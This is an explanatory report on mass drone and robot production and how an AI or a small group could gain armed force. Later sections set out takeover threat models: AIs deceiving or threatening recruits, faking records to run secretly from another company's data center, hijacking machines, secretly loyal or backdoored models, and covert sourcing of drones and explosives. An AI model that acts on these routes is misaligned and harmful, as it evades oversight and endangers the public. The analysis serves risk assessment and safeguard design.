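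Cheap parts were a bigger reason, because they let workshops start building drones without first building a factory. More than 160 Ukrainian companies now make FPV drones, from large factories to small teams, according to the security council. The council says FPVs appeared at the front in 2023 because the army was short of artillery shells. Ukraine had the parts, thousands of people who could solder, and an army that needed a substitute immediately.

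Feedback from the front then made the drones better. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new uncrewed system, and it can now take as little as two weeks. UA.News reports that the Defence Ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day, and that nearly 91% came from Ukrainian companies. Some of them must be bad, but a soldier told Steckler that he and his comrades don't worry about that: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." An army can do this with $500 drones because they are cheap to replace, but it couldn't do it with fighter jets.

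Russia's experience suggests that small companies aren't essential to high output, since Alabuga builds Gerans in one large complex. Small companies seem to matter more for adapting quickly, but their drones vary. Steckler found that fitting AI software to the many different handmade, printed and factory-built drones takes hours of engineering work. An AI that wanted a million identical drones might prefer Russia's approach, but its production would then depend on one large factory that an enemy could bomb.

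### American programs

The United States has the most expensive military in the world but has had much more trouble than Ukraine making cheap drones. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program meant to deliver several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler reports that it had delivered hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, American attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against the level of jamming in Ukraine.

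Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The program had no budget of its own, so it depended on money from the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of officers from the services chose the aircraft. Separate offices managed the purchase of the Switchblade aircraft and the munition it carries. Steckler also blames the weakness of American industry, but Replicator ordered $100,000 drones, so it was a poor test of how many cheap ones American factories could make.

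LUCAS, a long-range attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, went much better. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. In December, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that it had deployed a squadron of the drones, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The US first used them in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran, according to Simkins's *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026).

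That is fast, but the numbers are small. At the widely reported price of about $35,000 each, $30 million would buy fewer than 900 drones. The Pentagon announced in November that it had sent Central Command more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems in 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that over 24,000 of these were defences against drones and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones. By Syrskyi's estimate, Russia builds that many in a little over three days.

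#### Drone Dominance

Drone Dominance is the Pentagon's two-year, $1.1 billion attempt to buy small attack drones the way Ukraine does. Soldiers fly companies' drones in a contest called a Gauntlet, and the Pentagon orders from the winners. The Pentagon aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027. It also wants to raise its orders from 30,000 to 150,000 per phase and cut the price from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*.

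The first Gauntlet took place in early 2026, and in June the Pentagon said it had ordered 30,000 drones as a result. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) had found only 20,000 on the program's public leaderboard that month, because one of the winners had no contract yet. Deliveries were further behind, at about 2,960 drones, or about a third of the number Ukraine flies in a day. Neros, a Californian company, had shipped all 2,400 of the drones it owed, and nine other companies had shipped about 560 between them.

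The drones are improving quickly. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that all 11 models tested at long distance in the second Gauntlet, in late summer, reached 15 kilometers. Only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometers. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. With the first order, that makes about 90,000, or ten days' worth at 9,000 a day. Two more main rounds should follow, about six months apart.

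Much of the expertise is still Ukrainian. The winner of the first Gauntlet was a British company flying a Ukrainian-designed fiber-optic drone. Six of the eight companies that qualified in the Pentagon's November test of reusable bomber drones were Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026). One of the other two, Swarm Defense, had built its prototype in two and a half weeks. American companies can apparently design drones quickly, but they have yet to show that they can build them at the Ukrainian rate.

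#### Is it really a hundred times more expensive?

One drone manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, and Steckler repeats the claim. The Switchblade does cost at least 100 times as much as a cheap Ukrainian FPV, but the comparison is unfair because the Switchblade is more complex and the Pentagon bought it through its usual process.

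Drone Dominance is a better comparison. Its $5,000 drones cost ten times as much as a $500 Ukrainian drone, and a $3,000 drone would cost six times as much. Steckler notes that many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers. A drone with no Chinese parts would probably cost more, though a hundred times more seems unlikely for anything bought in large numbers.

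#### The budget

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that absorbed Replicator. The office had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The request covers training, maintenance and larger machines as well as small drones, and the Pentagon would have up to five years to spend the money. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* that the request comes to more than $74 billion when defences against drones are included, triple the year before.

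The Pentagon can't spend the money it has requested until Congress approves it. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* counts the group's funding as part of a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that Congress passes separately from its yearly defense spending. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended an extra $92 billion for a list of priorities that includes drones, but warned that one-time funding would not be enough. Companies build factories only if they expect orders to continue. Actual spending on uncrewed systems has been much lower, at a little over $6 billion in the year to November 2026, MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS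 to CENTCOM* (2026).

### What China could make

China publishes no figures for military drone production. TechRadar puts the country's total output, including civilian drones, at about 2 million a year. Most are cheap civilian models, and the total would be less than half of Ukraine's. The trade press reported in late 2024 that Poly Technologies, a Chinese state-owned arms company, had disclosed an order for nearly a million small attack drones for delivery by 2026. Beijing hasn't confirmed the order, and it is unknown whether the company delivered the drones.

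These figures probably understate what China could do in a war. Its factories already supply many of the motors, cameras and batteries for the millions of drones that Ukraine and Russia assemble each year. If China kept those parts, it could presumably assemble at least as many drones itself, and its enemies would find it harder to make theirs. Steckler warns that the United States would need substitutes for Chinese components, that these substitutes don't yet exist, and that it might be too late to develop them once a major war began.

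### The cost of ten million drones

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that a tiny group could one day control an army of 10 million autonomous drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). That is just over a year of Ukraine's planned FPV production. Using them all at 9,000 a day would take about three years.

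Ten million FPV drones would cost $5 billion to $10 billion at Ukrainian prices of $500 to $1,000 each, or $30 billion to $50 billion at American prices of $3,000 to $5,000. The top of the American range is slightly less than the Pentagon's request for autonomous warfare. Adding The Fourth Law's $300 guidance modules to the FPVs would cost another $3 billion. Ten million Switchblades would cost $1 trillion, about as much as the whole American defense budget for 2026.

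The table estimates what the drones would take to build. The amounts per drone are round assumptions, since models vary.

| | For each drone | For 10 million | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 4 | 40 million | 13 to 15 months of motors for Ukraine's planned FPVs |
| Magnets | 40 grams | 400 tonnes | About 0.2% of world output in a year |
| Battery cells | 200 watt-hours | 2 gigawatt-hours | About 0.2% of world output, or 33,000 electric cars |
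| Explosives | 1.5 kilograms | 15,000 tonnes | About 1.5 million large artillery shells |
| Assembly | 5 hours | 50 million hours | 25,000 people working for a year |

The force would use very little of the world's supply of magnets or battery cells. Even if China refused to sell and the rest of the world made only 2% of all magnets, about 4,000 tonnes a year, the drones would need only a tenth of that. Getting the magnets would still be difficult, because carmakers and others already buy them and few factories outside China make drone motors. The battery estimate is a little optimistic, since drones need cells that release their energy quickly and car factories can't immediately switch to making them.

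Explosives are a bigger problem. NATO officials estimated in 2024 that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, so the force would need about as much explosive as Russia puts into six months of shells. A large country could supply that over a few years if it cut back on other munitions. A private group couldn't supply that much unnoticed.

Computers might also run short if the drones had to choose their own targets. At $250 each, 10 million Nvidia Jetson modules would cost $2.5 billion. Nvidia's revenue from cars and robots was $1.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so it would have to expand production a lot. Russia has obtained thousands of these computers despite American export rules, but an order for millions would be impossible to hide from Nvidia.

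Only 25,000 people could assemble the drones in a year, and about 8,300 could do it in three. If each drone took ten hours instead of five, these numbers would double. Wages for 25,000 people would come to $150 million a year in Ukraine and $1.5 billion in the United States. The table leaves out the people who make the parts. There are probably many more of them, but most work for companies that also supply toys, cars and phones, and they wouldn't have to know about the drones or agree to build them.

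Launching the drones would be harder to staff than assembling them. To launch all 10 million within a month, the force would have to fly about 333,000 a day, 37 times Ukraine's rate. Based on the earlier estimate of 5,400 people for 9,000 drones a day, that would take 200,000 people. Even if each person supervised 25 drones, including scouts, it would take about 69,000.

Keeping so many drones in storage would be wasteful too. Batteries lose capacity with age, and each side changes its jamming and its drones every few months. A force that took three years to build would include many drones that the enemy had already learned to stop. A steady supply of new drones is more useful than a stockpile of old ones, so whoever controls the force must also keep control of its factories.

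Ten million long-range drones at $35,000 each would cost $350 billion, and Russia would need 68 years to build them at 400 a day. FPVs are cheaper mainly because they are small and rarely fly more than 20 kilometers, so somebody has to bring them close to their targets.

A coup or takeover might need far fewer drones. One hundred thousand FPVs would cost $50 million to $100 million at Ukrainian prices, and 250 people could assemble them in a year. Several companies in Ukraine already operate at that scale. At Ukraine's rate of use, the drones would last 11 days.

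## Supplying, repairing and replacing machines without human workers

An FPV drone's battery lasts well under an hour, so people near the front have to carry, charge and arm the drones. A force without people would need machines to do this work and to run the rest of the supply chain, including the mines.

### Getting drones to the front

Small drones need little electricity or cargo space. If all 9,000 drones that Ukraine launches in a day were FPVs with 200-watt-hour batteries, charging them would take 1,800 kilowatt-hours, about what 60 American homes use in a day. If each weighed three kilograms with its explosive, the day's supply would weigh 27 tonnes, or about two truckloads. But trucks can't safely reach 900 crews hiding in tree lines and cellars. Each crew needs 30 kilograms a day, so one Ratel-M, the small Ukrainian ground robot, could supply about ten of them. This helps explain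 why most ground robot missions are supply runs.

Charging is fairly easy to automate. Several companies sell docks, weatherproof boxes in which a scouting drone lands, recharges and waits for its next flight, and some American police departments already launch drones from them remotely. These docks don't attach warheads, and launch vehicles such as China's Atlas carry drones that were armed at a depot. Repairs are harder to automate. Drones that survive a mission come back with broken propellers, motors and antennas, and a soldier with a soldering iron usually fixes them.

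### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, showed in June 2025 that a few people can bring drones near a distant target. It attacked Russian bomber bases with FPV drones launched from trucks parked a few miles away. Digital Today reports that the SBU smuggled the drones into Russia as parts and assembled them there. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Ukrainian operatives brought in around 150 drones and 300 explosive payloads and hid the drones in wooden cabins on ordinary cargo trucks.

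Forces News, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a couple, the Tymofeyevs, spent 18 months buying vehicles, hiring truck drivers and planning routes. The drivers didn't know what they were carrying, and SBU officers secretly checked that none of them had links to the Russian security services. Batteries and solar panels in the cabins that held the drones kept them charged and in contact, so nobody had to tend them on the road. On 1 June the SBU launched the attack remotely.

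Nobody has published the total number of people involved. President Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones and as many pilots. Adding the couple and one driver for each of the five trucks gives at least 124 people, or more than one per drone, not counting the officers who planned the operation or whoever built the cabins. But most of them were never in Russia, and the five drivers couldn't refuse to take part because they didn't know about the attack.

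Estimates of the damage vary widely. The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 12 of them, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), while The Washington Post found at least 12 damaged aircraft in satellite images. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage showed up to 23 affected. By The Insider's counts, the SBU used about eight drones for each aircraft destroyed, or five for each one affected. By the SBU's own count, it used fewer than three drones for each aircraft hit. The independent counts may be too low, since satellites can miss light damage.

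The SBU also claimed to have struck 34% of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. Janes, which covers the attack in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), had counted 129 of these bombers beforehand. Even if every aircraft in The Insider's counts was one of them, the share would be 12 to 18%. That would still be a remarkable result for drones that together cost perhaps $100,000.

The plan was fragile, though, because a driver who doesn't know what he is carrying can't look after it. The SBU targeted five bases, but the munitions meant for one of them, Ukrainka, exploded on the way there, according to Janes.

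An AI could do much of the Tymofeyevs' work online, since it was mostly buying, hiring and planning, but it would still need people to assemble and load the drones. The operation also depended on surprise and took a year and a half to deliver 117 drones, about 1% of what Ukraine uses in a day. Coup plotters might need only one such attack, but a force that had to fight for months would need regular deliveries, which are much harder to hide.

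### Links that other people own

The SBU controlled the launch through Russia's own mobile networks, Digital Today reports. A defender can cut this kind of link by switching off mobile internet. Russia has often done this across whole regions when it expects drones, but the shutdowns also stop its own residents from paying by phone or calling a taxi.

Ukraine relies heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Units use it to send video to headquarters and to fly some of their heavy bombers from hundreds of kilometers away. This gives SpaceX a great deal of power over how Ukraine fights. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet. On 24 July 2025 a software fault took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone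 forces said it had gone down along the entire front. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked terminals that weren't on an approved list, which cut off Russian units that had been using Starlink without permission.

An AI or a group of plotters would have the same problem if SpaceX, or a government able to give it orders, turned against them. They could use other links, but fiber-optic cable reaches only tens of kilometers and jammers can block radio. Satellites of their own would take years to launch. Onboard software can let a drone attack without a link, but the commander still has to learn what happened and redirect the next drones. A large AI model in a distant data center can't do that without a connection. A smaller model on a computer near the front might manage, though probably with worse judgement.

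### From trucks back to the mines

Freight needs fewer drivers than it used to. Rio Tinto, a mining company, runs iron ore trains in Western Australia with nobody on board, and software drives Waymo's taxis on city streets. Most trucks still have a driver, and people do much of the loading. Roads and railways are easy to hit but usually quick to repair, and traffic can go around the damage. Road crews do the repairs by hand and with machines they drive.

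Plants that make electronic parts already automate much of their work. Machines place tiny components on circuit boards much faster than a person can, but technicians keep them supplied and running. Small workshops can do the final assembly of drones almost anywhere, so an enemy would have trouble bombing them all and would do better to attack the few plants that make magnets or explosives.

Rio Tinto also uses driverless trucks in its mines and monitors them from a control centre more than 1,000 kilometers away, but workers still do the maintenance on site. A mine is hard to destroy, but the world sometimes gets nearly all of a material from one place. Most of the very pure quartz that chipmakers need comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there for a couple of weeks in 2024. Chipmakers had enough in stock to carry on, but a much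 longer stoppage would have been more serious. Globaia, a map of the AI supply chain, lists 109 stages from raw materials to finished services. In 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

Software balances the power grid from minute to minute, but repair crews have to go out to fix broken lines and transformers. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. Replacing a large transformer can take two years or more because few factories make them. Electricity is probably the part of the supply chain most exposed to attack and most dependent on skilled people.

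#### Data centers

The AI itself depends on data centers, which rely on that same grid. Building data centers takes many workers. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* says that companies can't wire or cool new ones without electricians, pipefitters and welders. It adds that industry leaders increasingly see a shortage of these workers as a limit on growth.

A data center takes far fewer people to run than to build. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of these failures, and only three needed serious human effort, though technicians still had to replace broken machines. If 10% of the working processors failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after six and a half years. The power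 would probably fail before then, since backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days.

A data center is also a large building at a known address, so attackers can easily find it. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted its cloud services in the region. A government wouldn't need drones against a data center in its own country, because it could cut the power. But destroying one site wouldn't necessarily destroy the AI. The files that make up a model are easy to copy, so the AI would lose some capacity but could continue elsewhere. To stop it completely, governments would need to find every data center with a copy and agree to shut them all down.

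### What self-sufficiency would require

Cotra counts AI as self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human died. In a January 2026 essay, she says the AIs would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the chips and build new power stations. Eventually they would need new science, because they would use up the easiest sources of energy and materials.

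Cotra's test concerns the machines already in place as well as what AI systems can do. An AI that could run a power station wouldn't pass if people still ran all the power stations. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee's experience with delivery robots and driverless taxis suggests that automation would take longer. Cotra answers that the AI industry is less regulated and keener on new technology than most industries.

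The weaker versions of the test may matter more for a takeover. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain of dependence and track how that number falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with people it had coerced or won over.

Lee doesn't think a few thousand people would be enough, even with millions of robots. If an essential metal comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when a robot gets stuck. He expects companies to use specialised machines for up to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that costs less than a robot that can do everything. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually do the rest too. She also thinks AI could learn what chip workers know but haven't written down, by training on their tasks or by trial and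 error. Both would change their minds if robots became useful much faster or slower than they expect.

Cotra concedes that AIs could take over while still needing people for important physical jobs. How much this would protect people depends on whether the workers would strike. Workers in occupied Europe mostly kept the power stations running during the Second World War, because their families needed light and heat too. Many people would probably do the same under an AI that kept paying wages. The smaller number of specialists who repair chipmaking machines would be a bigger problem for the AI, since they are hard to replace and would know they were working for it.

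### How many robots there are

Factories have far more robots than armies do. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Nearly all are mechanical arms that weld, lift or paint at a fixed spot. Companies installed more than 600,000 new ones in 2025, including 354,000 in China and about 38,500 in the United States. China's share of new installations rose to 59%, from 54% in 2024, when it installed 295,000, according to the federation.

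Counts of humanoid robots are far less reliable. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100 and another's of more than 22,000. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000, with China shipping more than 19,000 of them. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. The counts differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. According to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), Unitree, one of the two largest makers, complains that its rival AgiBot counts robots with a human-shaped torso on wheels as humanoids.

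Few of these robots make or move goods. According to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint, cited by El Diario Web, 33.6% went into entertainment, 27% into data collection and research, and 19% into guiding visitors in public places. Only 12.8% went into manufacturing and 4.9% into logistics, which together would be about 3,900 robots in six months. Factories probably installed more than 80 times as many industrial arms in that time.

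An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that, according to a different research firm, industry and commerce take more than 70% of humanoids. This may be compatible with Counterpoint's figure, since Counterpoint's categories also add up to about 70% if shows and visitor guides count as commerce. The same article says that the number of humanoids doing economically valuable work is still fairly small. It also says that in late July the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, so American buyers may have to wait for more expensive ones.

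Production is growing fast from this low base. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, they would make 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers already use them for inspection and security. Companies made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms took about eight years to double.

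### Robots that build robots

A factory that needs human workers can grow only as fast as its owners can hire them. If robots could do all the work in a factory, including building more robots and factories, each generation of robots and factories could build a larger one. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay published by the research group Forethought in 2025, describes three stages. In the first, AI would direct human workers and make them much more productive. In the second, robots would replace the workers, and robots and factories could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third, much later, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

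The yearly figure assumes that AI can do all human thinking work and control robots well enough to do the physical work too. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches nearly the same rate by another method. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and of their buildings and equipment. He then replaces human labor with robots and computer chips, and calculates how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested its output in more machines.

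He estimates that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's rich economies grow much more slowly because they consume about four fifths of what they make and lack the workers to staff extra factories. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips wouldn't change the growth rate significantly. That weakens Lee's argument about repairs, since a robot that wears out ten times as fast costs roughly ten times as much for each year of work. But the argument still partly holds, because robots would also have to do the repairs.

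How soon this would matter depends on the starting number of robots as well as the doubling time. The table starts from either 50,000 robots, roughly a year's output of humanoids, or the 5 million industrial robots, which is generous because most of them are fixed in place. The two larger totals in the table are the ends of Lee's range for replacing human workers.

| Robots needed | From 50,000, doubling every year | From 50,000, doubling every three years | From 5 million, doubling every year | From 5 million, doubling every three years |
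|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 years | 23 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 100 million | 11 years | 33 years | 4 years | 13 years |
| 1 billion | 14 years | 43 years | 8 years | 23 years |

This growth would start only once robots could do the work. In Binder's model, growth is also slow at first because the first robot factories compete with everyone else for machine tools and construction workers. Electricity output takes about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. Because of the slow start, the table's slower columns may describe the early years better, even if he is right about the later ones.

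#### Building the plants

According to Denain and Rivière's report, ordinary engineers could take six to nine months to build a robot factory in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant takes six to ten months. If factories took two years to build and output doubled every year, three would have to be under construction for each one in operation. If they took nine months, two for every three in operation would be enough. China could plausibly keep that up for a while, but most other countries would have trouble doing so without construction robots.

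Wars have pushed production up at similar rates. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, after car factories switched to making weapons. Building up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing took four years, even with huge government funding.

#### Parts and materials

A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output of reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses. Suppliers can expand, because reducers are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable within three years of a sudden jump in demand, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. The range of 1.5 to 3 million implies that output doubles every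 9 to 12 months from its starting level.

A small robot industry could double every year, even with human workers, by taking steel, power and machine tools from the rest of the economy. Once robots used a large share of those supplies, mines and power stations would have to double too, and only Binder's calculation covers that stage. He argues that minerals wouldn't stop the doubling, because mining is only about 1% of output and its costs could rise a lot before they mattered. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If the economy switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of burning more coal and gas, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

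Claims of much faster growth have less support. A passage in the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* notes that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and suggests that robots made of living tissue could do the same. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own, and argues that too few people have worked out how hard particular technologies would be to develop, even with a vast number of AI researchers.

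#### Hands, and the jobs that are left over

Binder doesn't think robots need human hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and he thinks engineers could redesign tools to fit robots. The comparison is a little too favorable to robots, because most people who use a hook also have a natural hand, but it supports his view that control matters more than the gripper. Operators have also done delicate work with remote manipulators for decades, including handling radioactive material. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace a $30-an-hour worker and recover its price in six weeks. That leaves out repairs and stoppages. A robot that worked only 40 hours a week would take 25 weeks, which would still be a very good investment.

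He also addresses jobs that resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That is a good reply to someone who doubts that growth could be fast, but it doesn't make the robots self-sufficient. Until somebody automated that last task, the machines would still stop if people stopped doing it.

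## How an AI could gain armed force: handover, hijacking or its own production

An AI could use machines people had already built, or get people to act for it, without waiting for robots that can build and repair each other. Holden Karnofsky made this case in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes, in answer to readers who doubted that software without a body could be dangerous. He was then helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic.

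### Karnofsky's argument

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a model can run a great many copies. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer, and assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and running it takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used to train it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would still be 30 million.

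Karnofsky compares these copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. They could earn money, do research and break into computers, but would need people or machines on Earth to do anything physical. He suggests that AIs could recruit people by deceiving them, threatening them or honestly promising to treat them better after a takeover. They could also operate robots and military equipment remotely.

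The AIs run on servers that people can switch off, so they would need at least one protected headquarters where they could run servers and factories and build weapons. A human ally could rent the property, so that it looked like any other business. The AIs could also fake their records to make a company believe they were working for it while they used its data center for themselves. Or they could make a deal with a government. Karnofsky thinks a headquarters could eventually become too dangerous to attack, as many small countries are.

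Of these options, secretly running its operations from another company's data center seems the most practical for an AI, because the company's staff would supply the electricity, replace broken processors and guard the building until someone noticed.

AIs could get enough weapons to defeat an army in three ways, each of which would spare them some of the work of building a force.

| Route | What the AI or plotters avoid | What they still need |
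|---|---|---|
| Handover: an army automates by choice | Building or paying for weapons, and breaking into them | Control over what the army's software obeys, and crews and suppliers who keep working |
| Hijacking: someone takes over existing machines | Building or paying for machines | A way into many machines at once, and weapons if the machines have none |
| Own production | Permission, and breaking into anything | Money, parts, explosives, helpers and secrecy |

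### Handover by choice

Armies are giving machines more of the work because they expect to fight better that way. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* presents Bloomberg's findings. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person starts an action to systems in which AI starts it and people monitor. It also states that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

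A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That can be true of current practice without contradicting the doctrine, which describes the future.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command will build drones and robots and provide them to the whole military. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had given the Pentagon several early deadlines for setting it up.

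#### What happens when nobody can refuse

*AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson and others at Forethought, explains why replacing people with machines could be dangerous even if every weapon worked as its makers intended. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce, and all of these people can refuse. If machines replaced them and obeyed one person, that person would need nobody's agreement. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough when other units stayed out of the way.

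Such a refusal happened recently in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough members got inside to vote down martial law. It lasted about six hours, and courts later credited its quick end to citizens who resisted and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If robots had been sent instead, their software would have determined how they acted when the president and parliament disagreed.

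That choice would be hard to program well. Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make military AI obey the law, but a head of state is usually also the lawful commander of the armed forces. A developer might train a system to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first. Davidson and his co-authors would like such systems to refuse illegal orders, even when a leader insists they are legal. Officers may not want weapons that might refuse their orders, especially in a war, when armies are most likely to deploy systems in a hurry.

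The authors say all this depends on AI far more capable than today's. Until such AI exists, the people who load and launch an army's drones could refuse to help if they knew where the drones were going.

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei says his main fear about autonomous weapons is that they need too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies, including his own. He thinks democracies need these weapons to resist autocracies, but he wants stronger oversight of them, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

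#### Secret loyalties

An army could also give its weapons to someone without knowing it. *AI-enabled coups* calls this a secret loyalty: an AI system appears to serve its owner but works for somebody else. In the paper's scenario, the head of an AI company first replaces many of the staff with AI systems that obey only him. He then tells those systems to train the next generation to be secretly loyal to him, and that generation trains the one after it. Years later the army buys a descendant of these systems for its drones. The army may test the drones carefully, but the loyalty was trained in long before the army became a customer.

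Researchers have shown that simple versions are possible. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the models this way took a good deal of technical work, so a company executive could hardly do the same today without some staff noticing. Davidson and his co-authors expect that to change once AI systems do most of the research.

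Finding a hidden aim may depend mostly on what auditors are allowed to see. In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, four teams examined a model that had been given a hidden aim. Three teams found it. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. This supports the Forethought proposal that outside auditors should get full access to the model, its training data and the code that trained it. The hidden aim in the experiment was fairly harmless, and no smarter AI was trying to conceal it, so the result is weak evidence of how auditors would do against a determined company.

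#### The proposed safeguards

The most direct safeguard that *AI-enabled coups* proposes is to divide control, so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would go through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones. American nuclear weapons partly work this way. At least two officers have to act together to launch a missile, but the president alone can decide to use one. A similar rule for drones would protect against a rogue commander but not against the head of state, whom the paper describes as one of the most likely people to attempt a coup.

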